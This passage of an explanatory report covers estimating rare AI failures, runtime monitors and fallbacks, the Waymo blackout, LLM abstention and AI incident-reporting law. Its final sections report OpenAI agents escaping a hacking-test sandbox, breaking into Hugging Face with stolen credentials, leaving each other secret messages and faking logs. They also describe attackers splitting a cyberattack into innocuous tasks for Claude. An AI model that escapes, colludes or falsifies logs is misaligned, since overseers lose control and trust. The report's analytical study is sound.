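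They also tested harmful requests on larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates differed from the reference by 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment and 26% for illegal goods. But the disinformation and hate failures occurred in about 2.6% and 3.8% of answers, so 1,024 ordinary samples, the number used in each run, would have contained about 27 and 39 of them. Only the illegal goods failures, at 0.25%, were rare enough to be difficult to count directly.

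Reichherzer and colleagues use the fact that developers often have two versions of a model, one from before and one from after safety training. Their method, ALE, reverses the effect of the training and then exaggerates the reversal. For each possible next token,

log p(α) = log p(before) + α · [log p(before) − log p(after)] − constant

Setting α = −1 gives the safer model, α = 0 gives the original one, and higher values make the failure more common. If the original model chooses an insecure token over a secure one 1% of the time and the safer model does so 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to about 9% at α = 1 and 51% at α = 2.

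ALE first scans a range of α values, measuring only how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, to choose a value at which failures should be common but not yet close to 100%. It then generates 1,024 answers at that value and checks them for failures. In the example with the secret tokens, α was 4.5 and 124 of the answers (12%) failed. ALE also uses the token probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extends a straight line back to the two real models.

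Suppose each step in α multiplies the failure rate by 4.5 (an invented figure). The original model, 4.5 steps away, would have a rate of about 1.4 in 10,000, and the safer model, 5.5 steps away, about 3 in 100,000. If the true factor is 4, the safer model's rate should be nearly twice as high, because a small error in the slope compounds with each step.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, all for short pieces of code from versions of Qwen3-8B, and 37 were within a factor of three. On the more complex programming tasks, one estimate was five times too high and another about eight times too low. Importance sampling on the same answers was often more accurate, but it failed when the exaggerated model made different mistakes from the real one. On one task, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the exaggerated model's failures. Importance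 sampling gave an estimate about 75 times too low there, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

### The choice of inputs and failures

All these methods estimate how often a chosen set of inputs produces a failure that someone has defined. The choice of inputs or the definition of failure can affect the estimate more than the method's own error does. For example, if a trick that makes a model give harmful answers spreads online, the failure rate could rise from one query in a million to one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that people who seek harmful answers do not adapt to the model, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

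One response is to keep the sample up to date. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities during operation. If these rise faster than forecast, the developer can act before the first failure. This should work for gradual changes, but it gives less protection against a trick that works reliably the first time someone tries it.

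Wu and Hilton discuss a more ambitious reply, which is to test on a distribution so wide that every possible input has some probability. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. The mathematics is simple. If no input is more than k times as probable in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ k · failure rate in the test

If k is 1,000, a failure rate of one in a billion in the test guarantees a rate of at most one in a million in use, however users behave within that limit. For text, though, k can be enormous. If the test consists of 20 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, a prompt that makes up one in a million real queries is more than 10⁸⁷ times as probable in use as in the test. A practical test would need a wide distribution that still resembles real text, but Wu and Hilton's methods so far require tokens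 to be drawn independently. The definition of failure would also have to be strict enough that random text could not trigger it by accident.

Defining the failure is also difficult. A single token is easy to check for, but developers worry about failures such as faulty code or dangerous advice. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could act as the judge, for example by checking whether a program contains errors. The estimate then measures how often the judge flags an answer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand and real failures occur once in a million, about 1,000 of every 1,001 flags are false alarms, however accurate the sampling is.

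Definitions of failure also change as people discover new kinds of harm. Importance sampling then works poorly, because it concentrates on the original failure and may rarely produce the new one. Liu and colleagues show that their weighted samples remain valid, since all the text comes from the unmodified model. In one test, they lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the failure more than six times as common. Estimates from the existing samples were off by 1% to 14%, compared with about 60% for two importance sampling methods. The same samples can therefore be reused when a definition is broadened, but someone still has to notice that the old definition was too narrow.

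## Recognising a corner case in operation and falling back safely

Testing leaves some corner cases undiscovered. Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A running system therefore needs a monitor, a program that runs alongside the model, scores how suspicious each input looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It also needs a fallback after an alarm, such as stopping or asking a person. During operation, the monitor has no correct answers to compare the model's outputs with, so it has to measure something that tends to accompany errors.

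### Confidence and the errors it misses

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the model's own probability for its answer falls below a threshold, say 70%. This takes almost no extra computation, but it misses every error that the model makes with high confidence. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitors for laser-based object detection, points out that a detector that overlooks an object completely may output no detection at all, which leaves no confidence to check. The output for a missed pedestrian can therefore be the same as the output for an empty road.

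Confident errors are common on strange inputs because of how classifiers compute probabilities. With two classes, the model gives each a score and converts the difference d into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Training controls the score d, which the network converts into a probability, only for inputs like the training examples. Far from those examples, many common networks are almost linear, so moving an input twice as far in the same direction can roughly double d. If d goes from 3 to 6, the probability rises from 95% to 99.8%, even though the second input is less like the training examples than the first.

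Calibration holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence for a group of images, five-sixths of them taken by day and one-sixth at night. It is right on 98% of the day images and 50% of the night images, or 90% overall, so it is perfectly calibrated for this group. If the share of night images rises to half, the model is right on only 74% but still reports 90%. The developer could recalibrate with labelled images from the new conditions, but no such images exist for a kind of input that nobody has encountered yet.

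### Disagreement, distance and reconstruction

Comparing the outputs of several models can reveal corner cases during operation as well as in test images. A less resource-intensive version runs one model several times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares different kinds of perception models in a car and reports that this detected inconsistencies between them. Disagreement can reveal a pedestrian whom one model overlooked, as long as the models differ enough for another to detect her. Different sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner, are less likely to fail together, but *TRIM* notes that manufacturers cannot always justify the cost of extra sensors just for monitoring.

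A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. Comparing raw pixels would be of little use, because two pictures of the same street can differ in every pixel. Schmidt and colleagues use the network's activations instead. They pass every training image through the first part of the network, average the activations over the whole image and store the resulting list of numbers. For a new image they compute the same kind of list, Z′, and find the 50th closest of the stored lists, Z₍₅₀₎:

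score = −‖Z′ − Z₍₅₀₎‖²

A very negative score means the image is far from all but a few training images. The other version fits a mixture of bell curves to the stored lists and uses the density at Z′ as the score.

The fourth signal is a failure to reconstruct the input. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, then rebuilds it. It is trained only on ordinary images, so it should rebuild strange ones badly, and the difference between the original and the copy is the score. Bolte applies the same logic by comparing each video frame with a predicted one.

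### Which monitor suits which corner case

Breitenstein and colleagues match such methods to their five levels of corner case. The table lists their main suggestions and the biggest difficulty with each.

| Level | Suggested monitor | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | For dead pixels, comparison with a predicted frame; for glare, a classifier trained on examples | Few driving images with labelled glare exist |
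| Domain | Distance between the features of new images and of training images | A measure developed on one new setting may not work in a third |
| Object | Uncertainty for each pixel, or comparison with a generated image | Training on odd objects favours similar ones |
| Scene | A count of objects; uncertainty about misplaced ones | Someone must decide how many is too many |
| Scenario | Comparison of each frame with a predicted one | There are too many dangerous sequences to record |

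For most levels, they recommend training the monitor only on normal data. A monitor trained to detect bears and lions may learn to find large animals and miss a sofa. They also found plain reconstruction less useful than the alternatives for unknown objects and for scenarios.

Some dangerous situations contain nothing a monitor can detect. Schmidt and colleagues mention children who may run out from behind parked cars. Before a child appears, the image shows only ordinary parked cars, so the vehicle has to slow down based on general knowledge about streets, whatever score the image gets.

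### Fog and lost cargo

Schmidt and colleagues divide corner cases into two kinds and use a separate monitor for each. A semantic corner case is something new in a familiar-looking scene, such as a bear. A covariate corner case is a change in the whole image, such as fog, while the objects remain familiar.

For new objects they rely on two existing networks, U3HS and P2F, which label every pixel and output an amount of evidence κ for each of K classes. The uncertainty at a pixel is

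u = K / Σκ

With 19 classes and κ = 1 for each, the uncertainty u is 1. If the total evidence rises to 190, u falls to 0.1. A cluster of uncertain pixels suggests an unknown object. Schmidt and colleagues show sample pictures in which both networks pick out a frisbee and a bear. The researchers refer to earlier papers for measurements.

They tested the monitors for whole-image changes more thoroughly. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of city street images, and checked how well each monitor distinguished these images from those in other sets. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a monitor rates a random image from the other set as more suspicious than a random Cityscapes image. Guessing would score 50.

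| Other set of images | Bell curves | 50th neighbour | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| Another driving collection (A2D2) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Cityscapes with rain | 99.1 | 98.9 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with fog | 84.5 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

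Distance from the training data works far better here than uncertainty averaged over the image. U3HS usually gave lower uncertainty for Indian roads than for the streets it was trained on. One reason is that averaging hides local uncertainty. If the uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.9 on a thousandth of the pixels, the average rises only to 0.1008. Schmidt and colleagues also cite poor calibration, since neither network was trained on unfamiliar images, and note that both were designed to find small unknown objects.

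The scores near 100 may overstate how well the distance monitors detect danger. Different collections come from different cameras, so a monitor that detects an unfamiliar camera would score well on this test without detecting anything dangerous. Scores are lowest on the foggy images, which are Cityscapes pictures with artificial fog added, so a monitor cannot identify them by a change of camera.

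Schmidt and colleagues reply that light fog is hard to detect because it does little harm. As the fog thickened across three densities, the bell-curve monitor's score rose from 67.8 to 87.2 and then 98.5. P2F's labelling accuracy, measured by the overlap between predicted and true areas, fell from 75.8% to 73.6% and then 68.5%. It is encouraging that the monitor did best in the fog that reduced accuracy most, but the paper's correlations of over 90% between detection and accuracy rest on just three densities. For blocks of white pixels, which imitate a broken sensor, the paper leaves out the smallest blocks because the monitor could not reliably detect them.

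The combined test adds artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of road images with small obstacles such as lost cargo. Fog hardly affected P2F's ability to find the obstacles. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, P2F wrongly flagged 16.8% of the other pixels in clear air and 17.6% in the densest fog. U3HS wrongly flagged 26.1% in clear air but 45.4% in the lightest fog. The fog monitor did worse than on Cityscapes, scoring 88.2 in dense fog instead of 98.5. A system can therefore fail to detect the fog and, if it uses U3HS, also become less reliable at finding cargo because of it. Testing each monitor only on its own kind of corner case is therefore risky.

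### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Laboratory tests often contain about as many strange inputs as ordinary ones, but strange inputs are rarer in actual use. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a corner case, and a monitor catches 95% of corner cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. A million inputs contain 100 corner cases, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 inputs, which is about 105 false alarms for each true one. A car that uses this monitor to check ten images a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

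The best monitors in the Cityscapes test would do better than this, but still not well enough. Schmidt and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.33% for the bell-curve monitor on the ACDC images and 64% on the foggy images. If these rates are the share of ordinary images flagged when the monitor catches 95% of the strange ones, then at the same rarity the monitor would give about 35 false alarms for each true one on the ACDC images and about 6,700 on the foggy images.

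One remedy is to respond only when two monitors both raise an alarm. If each has the error rates in the example and their errors are independent, together they catch 90 of the 100 corner cases and raise only 100 false alarms. But the errors may not be independent, since a hard shadow could easily set off both monitors. The system also misses any corner case that only one monitor detects. Another remedy is to wait until the alarm has persisted over several images, which removes brief false alarms but delays the response.

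The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm the fallback itself can cause. With 106 alarms for every real corner case, an automatic response is worthwhile only if responding to the real one prevents more than 106 times the harm that a needless response causes. Easing off the accelerator may meet that test, but braking hard in fast traffic may not. It therefore makes sense to start with the mildest response and reserve drastic ones for stronger evidence.

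### Language models that decline to answer

In a language model, the usual fallback is to abstain, which means declining to answer. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes the difficulty of getting models to do this partly to training that rewards benchmark scores instead of awareness of limits. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, guessing is always worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns zero, a model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

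p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when its probability p of being correct is above 50%, and if it loses 9 points, only when p is above 90%. This rule requires a good estimate of p, so a model that is confidently wrong will still answer.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the answer is the wrong measure for some questions. A common method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and abstains if they differ too much. This can catch a wrong guess at a date. But if a question rests on a false premise, the model may accept the premise and give the same answer every time.

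The study divides a benchmark's questions into those the model answers correctly, those it gets wrong and those that nobody can answer. It finds that the signal needed to separate answerable from unanswerable questions differs from the one that separates right answers from wrong ones. The result held for five models and for real users' questions with false premises. According to the study, this is not limited to small models, but the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, has only 14 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models could behave differently. However, *EARS* (2026) reports that in tests with the AbstentionBench collection, even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained.

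A test of abstention also has to penalise needless refusals. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 are unanswerable because, for example, they omit a fact, contain a false premise or concern something nobody knows. A model that always refused would handle those correctly but fail on the 4,542 answerable ones.

The test's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions is still unlike ordinary use. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones (invented figures). On this test, it would abstain correctly about 2,940 times and needlessly about 450 times. If only 1% of users' questions were unanswerable, it would abstain correctly 8 times and needlessly 99 times per thousand questions.

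### Choosing a fallback

A needless refusal from a chatbot wastes a little time, and the user can rephrase the question. A car's fallback, however, has to be safe wherever the alarm occurs. Stopping is usually safe at the kerb, but in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing it may be more dangerous than driving on.

Handing over to a person works only if that person is attentive, has enough time and understands the scene. The operator in Tempe was looking down, and the remote assistant in Austin misjudged the school bus. A handover also takes seconds that the car may not have, so remote staff are better suited to helping a car that has already stopped.

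Another option is to switch to a simpler system, such as one that follows fixed rules and only keeps its lane and brakes. Engineers can check its behaviour more easily, but it still needs information about the road. If it uses the same faulty list of objects as the main system, it will brake for and miss the same things. *Connected Dependability Cage* includes an automatic switch to a deterministic fallback in its design, but its first evaluation tested the two monitors separately and did not test the switch.

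### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

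Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and several reports mistakenly describe them as more than 1,500 stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing three weeks before the filing, the company had spoken only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency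 vehicles.

A simple model shows how a precaution that works for one car can paralyse a fleet. Suppose there are N cars, the operators can answer c requests a minute, and each car drives for D minutes between requests. If the cars ask faster than the operators can answer, every car goes through a cycle of driving for D minutes and waiting for W. The operators complete c cycles a minute, so N = c · (D + W), and therefore

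W = N/c − D

In a hypothetical example, operators can answer 40 requests a minute from a fleet of 800 cars. Only the rough size of the fleet is real. If each car sends a request once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and few cars wait. If each car sends one after every 15 minutes of driving, the average wait settles at 5 minutes, with 200 cars stopped at any time. If each sends one after every 5 minutes of driving, the average wait rises to 15 minutes and 600 cars are stopped. Doubling the number of operators in that last case would still leave 400 cars waiting.

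KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, but does not give the number on duty that evening. Seventy may be enough when requests are unrelated, but requests during a power cut have a common cause and can arrive together, so the average number on an ordinary day is a poor guide to how many operators are needed.

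The telephone line for first responders was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one of them waited 53 minutes. A California law gives operators of driverless cars until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a person within 30 seconds. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation. The cars' caution at each intersection did not make the city as a whole safer.

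Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Its product director told city supervisors that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the model above, this is the most effective remedy because the queue disappears without extra staff if the cars go back to one request an hour.

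It also removes a safeguard from every car in the region at once. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, no operator will be there to correct it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this is safe. If none involved a failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 2,300. But Waymo's accounts do not separate the crossings an operator confirmed from those the cars made alone, and the bound assumes the crossings were independent.

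The change does little for other emergencies. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for backup remote operations. Extra operators would help with a surge in questions, but an earthquake could also cut the connection to the cars. They would then need a fallback that works without an answer from anyone, such as having each car find a place to park. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which takes one instruction to the fleet instead of hundreds of separate answers.

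Waiting is a safe fallback only for a limited time. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

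## What counts as an AI incident, and which incidents must be reported

Whether a robotaxi stranded by a flat battery counts as an AI incident depends on the definition, and legal definitions decide which failures a company has to report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policy standards, calls an event an AI incident if one or more AI systems have directly or indirectly led to harm, and calls a situation an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. In 2025 it added a common framework for what reports should record, so that researchers can compare incidents from different countries.

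The table applies these and related terms to an invented model that looks for bleeding in head scans.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The model gives a wrong answer | It misses a small bleed |
| Hazard | An event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm | A new scanner produces slightly different images, on which the model misses more bleeds |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm and did not | A doctor notices the missed bleed before the patient goes home |
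| Incident | An event in which the system's behaviour leads to harm | The patient goes home and needs an operation two days later |
| Serious incident | An incident above the threshold of harm that a law sets for reporting | The patient dies |

A hazard can last for months and lead to many wrong outputs, so it is better seen as a cause of near misses, incidents and serious incidents than as a milder category alongside them. The model makes the same mistake in all three. They differ in whether a doctor looked at the scan and how large the bleed was.

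A law that requires reports only of serious incidents therefore gives regulators a small and partly random sample of a model's failures. If one missed bleed in 200 leads to a death, the chance that 100 missed bleeds cause no deaths, and so no report, is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most AI laws require reports only after harm has occurred, whereas American road-safety law requires notice of defects. Waymo had to file a recall report about freeway construction zones although none of the known incidents there had caused a collision or an injury.

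### AI failures, security breaches and misuse

A simple test of whether an incident is specific to AI is whether the harm would have happened even if the model's output had been correct. If a thief copies patient files from a badly protected server that also runs the scan model, the incident is an ordinary security breach, because the model's accuracy is irrelevant. It is an ordinary software fault if the hospital's software attaches a correct result to the wrong patient.

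Misuse is harder to separate from model failure. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. State-linked attackers divided the operation into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Anthropic's model Claude without explaining their purpose. Claude did each task as requested, so the attack was misuse of a working tool. It was also a model failure if a good model should have recognised the pattern.

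The same event can also belong to different categories for different organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For Hugging Face this was a security breach, regardless of who or what caused it, while for OpenAI it was a failure to control its own agents.

The test also works poorly when the model is only part of the cause. In Tempe, the car's classifier made errors, but it was hand-written rules that turned them into a fatal delay. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars stopped because they were waiting for an operator, as their designers intended. A definition limited to wrong model outputs would leave out that evening's traffic jams and blocked fire engines.

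The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents avoids this difficulty by covering the whole system. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, an incident or malfunction can be a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, unexpected behaviour or downtime. Downtime often has nothing to do with machine learning. The breadth is sensible, because a company may need months to find out whether the model, the surrounding code or a person caused a failure, and the report can't wait that long.

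### The European threshold

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). In the wording given by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
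- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined. For example, "irreversible", read literally, excludes a power cut that ends after a day, even if it affects a third of a city.

The clause on fundamental rights has the opposite problem. It does not contain the word "serious", so a program that rejects one job applicant because of her ethnic origin might be reportable. The draft guidance narrows this considerably. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that infringements would be reportable only if they significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain regions and an identification system that often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds.

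The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue the guidance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a draft only on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The draft indicates how the Commission reads the law, but companies cannot treat its examples as settled.

### Two, ten and fifteen days

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where it occurred. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

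Some events have shorter limits. A provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and within ten days at most. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The limit may be longer for a death because a doctor can need time to work out why a patient died, whereas people notice a blackout immediately.

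The start of the reporting period is less clear. The article counts from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a hospital learns of a serious incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March. The provider has until 16 March if the hospital's knowledge counts, or until 25 March if only the provider's does. A provider can protect itself by requiring its customers to report problems at once, and it may send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

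After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

Some high-risk systems are largely exempt from the reporting duty. For AI in medical devices, paragraph 10 limits the duty to infringements of fundamental rights. The death in the head-scan example would be a serious incident under the Act's definition, but Article 73 would not require the provider to report it. Medical-device law would determine whether a report was required. A similar exemption covers certain other systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. These exemptions save companies from reporting the same incident twice, but they also mean that no single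 authority receives all the reports about AI.

The date Article 73 takes effect is also unclear. Artificialintelligenceact.eu lists it as 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the group of systems. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems. If the postponement includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as seems likely, no provider will have to report under Article 73 before December 2027, whatever its official starting date, although a cautious provider would do so anyway.

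### General-purpose models

The postponement does not affect the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the Act does not set a deadline in days.

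The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also quotes an executive at a software company who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

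Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. Hennis also notes that the Code mentions near misses three times, while the Act never does. Companies that sign the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can also require them to reassess their safety rules or update their report on a model. However, they only have to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

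### The American state laws

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

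New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in exactly the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm:

- theft of a model's parameters, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
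- catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage

The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

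The table compares the deadlines in the EU and California.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority | Disruption of critical infrastructure; widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
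| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | Developer to an appropriate authority | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum.

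AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that these similar laws could become a national standard in practice, since the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A shared definition is convenient for developers, but it means that if California's law doesn't cover an event, the other two probably won't either.

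### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable in California?

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The office added that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The break-in caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The law excludes only evaluations designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour in question, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* oversimplifies when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, and apparently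 did not expect an attack on a real company. They conclude that the exclusion arguably does not apply.

They were less sure about deception itself. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An agent that tries every available route to solve a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone. More evidence appeared in late August, when the research organisation METR published its investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying a log is much closer to deceiving the people who monitor it. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before METR published its investigation.

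The remaining condition, that the deception demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that hacking ability makes an agent more dangerous but that most improvements in capability do too, and that a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. One could reply that agents that escape from a closed environment, cooperate and attack a stranger's servers have shown several of the abilities that a catastrophe would require. The statute does not specify how much additional risk is material, and a company judging its own case has an obvious reason to set a high threshold.

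Their broader objection is that a company must establish whether its model deceived anyone, and what this implies about future catastrophes, before it can decide whether it has to report. A report is supposed to help answer those questions. This is a convincing argument against using such conditions as the reporting threshold, even for readers who agree with the state's decision in this case.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Wiener has an interest in defending that bill, and no authority ever had to interpret its terms because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

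### The same event under European law

In Europe, OpenAI did report the break-in. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relays a Reuters story, quotes Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic each told them about their incidents before making them public. It describes these briefings as voluntary, so OpenAI's briefing does not prove that the law required one.

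*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The table shows how the elements of Article 3(49) could apply to the break-in and to a second event, in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki.

| Element | Break-in at Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Yes, the agents left their closed environment | Probably, since OpenAI calls such behaviour unintended |
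| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Doubtful, as Hugging Face stopped the intrusion | No |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents obtained personal data | No published account of any |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, if a compromised server counts | Unlikely |

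The argument that the Hugging Face incident must be reported depends on the last two rows. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents used stolen credentials to break into the company's systems. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data about customers or partners. Even if they had, the incident would meet the draft guidance's threshold only if it interfered with rights significantly and on a large scale. The draft covers high-risk systems, but its reading of the shared definition would presumably also matter for general-purpose models.

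The argument from property avoids this problem, but "property" would have to include computer systems and the harm would have to be "serious", and neither term is defined. An intrusion that forces a company to rebuild servers and replace passwords could qualify because of the cost, but one that the company's staff stop within an hour might not.

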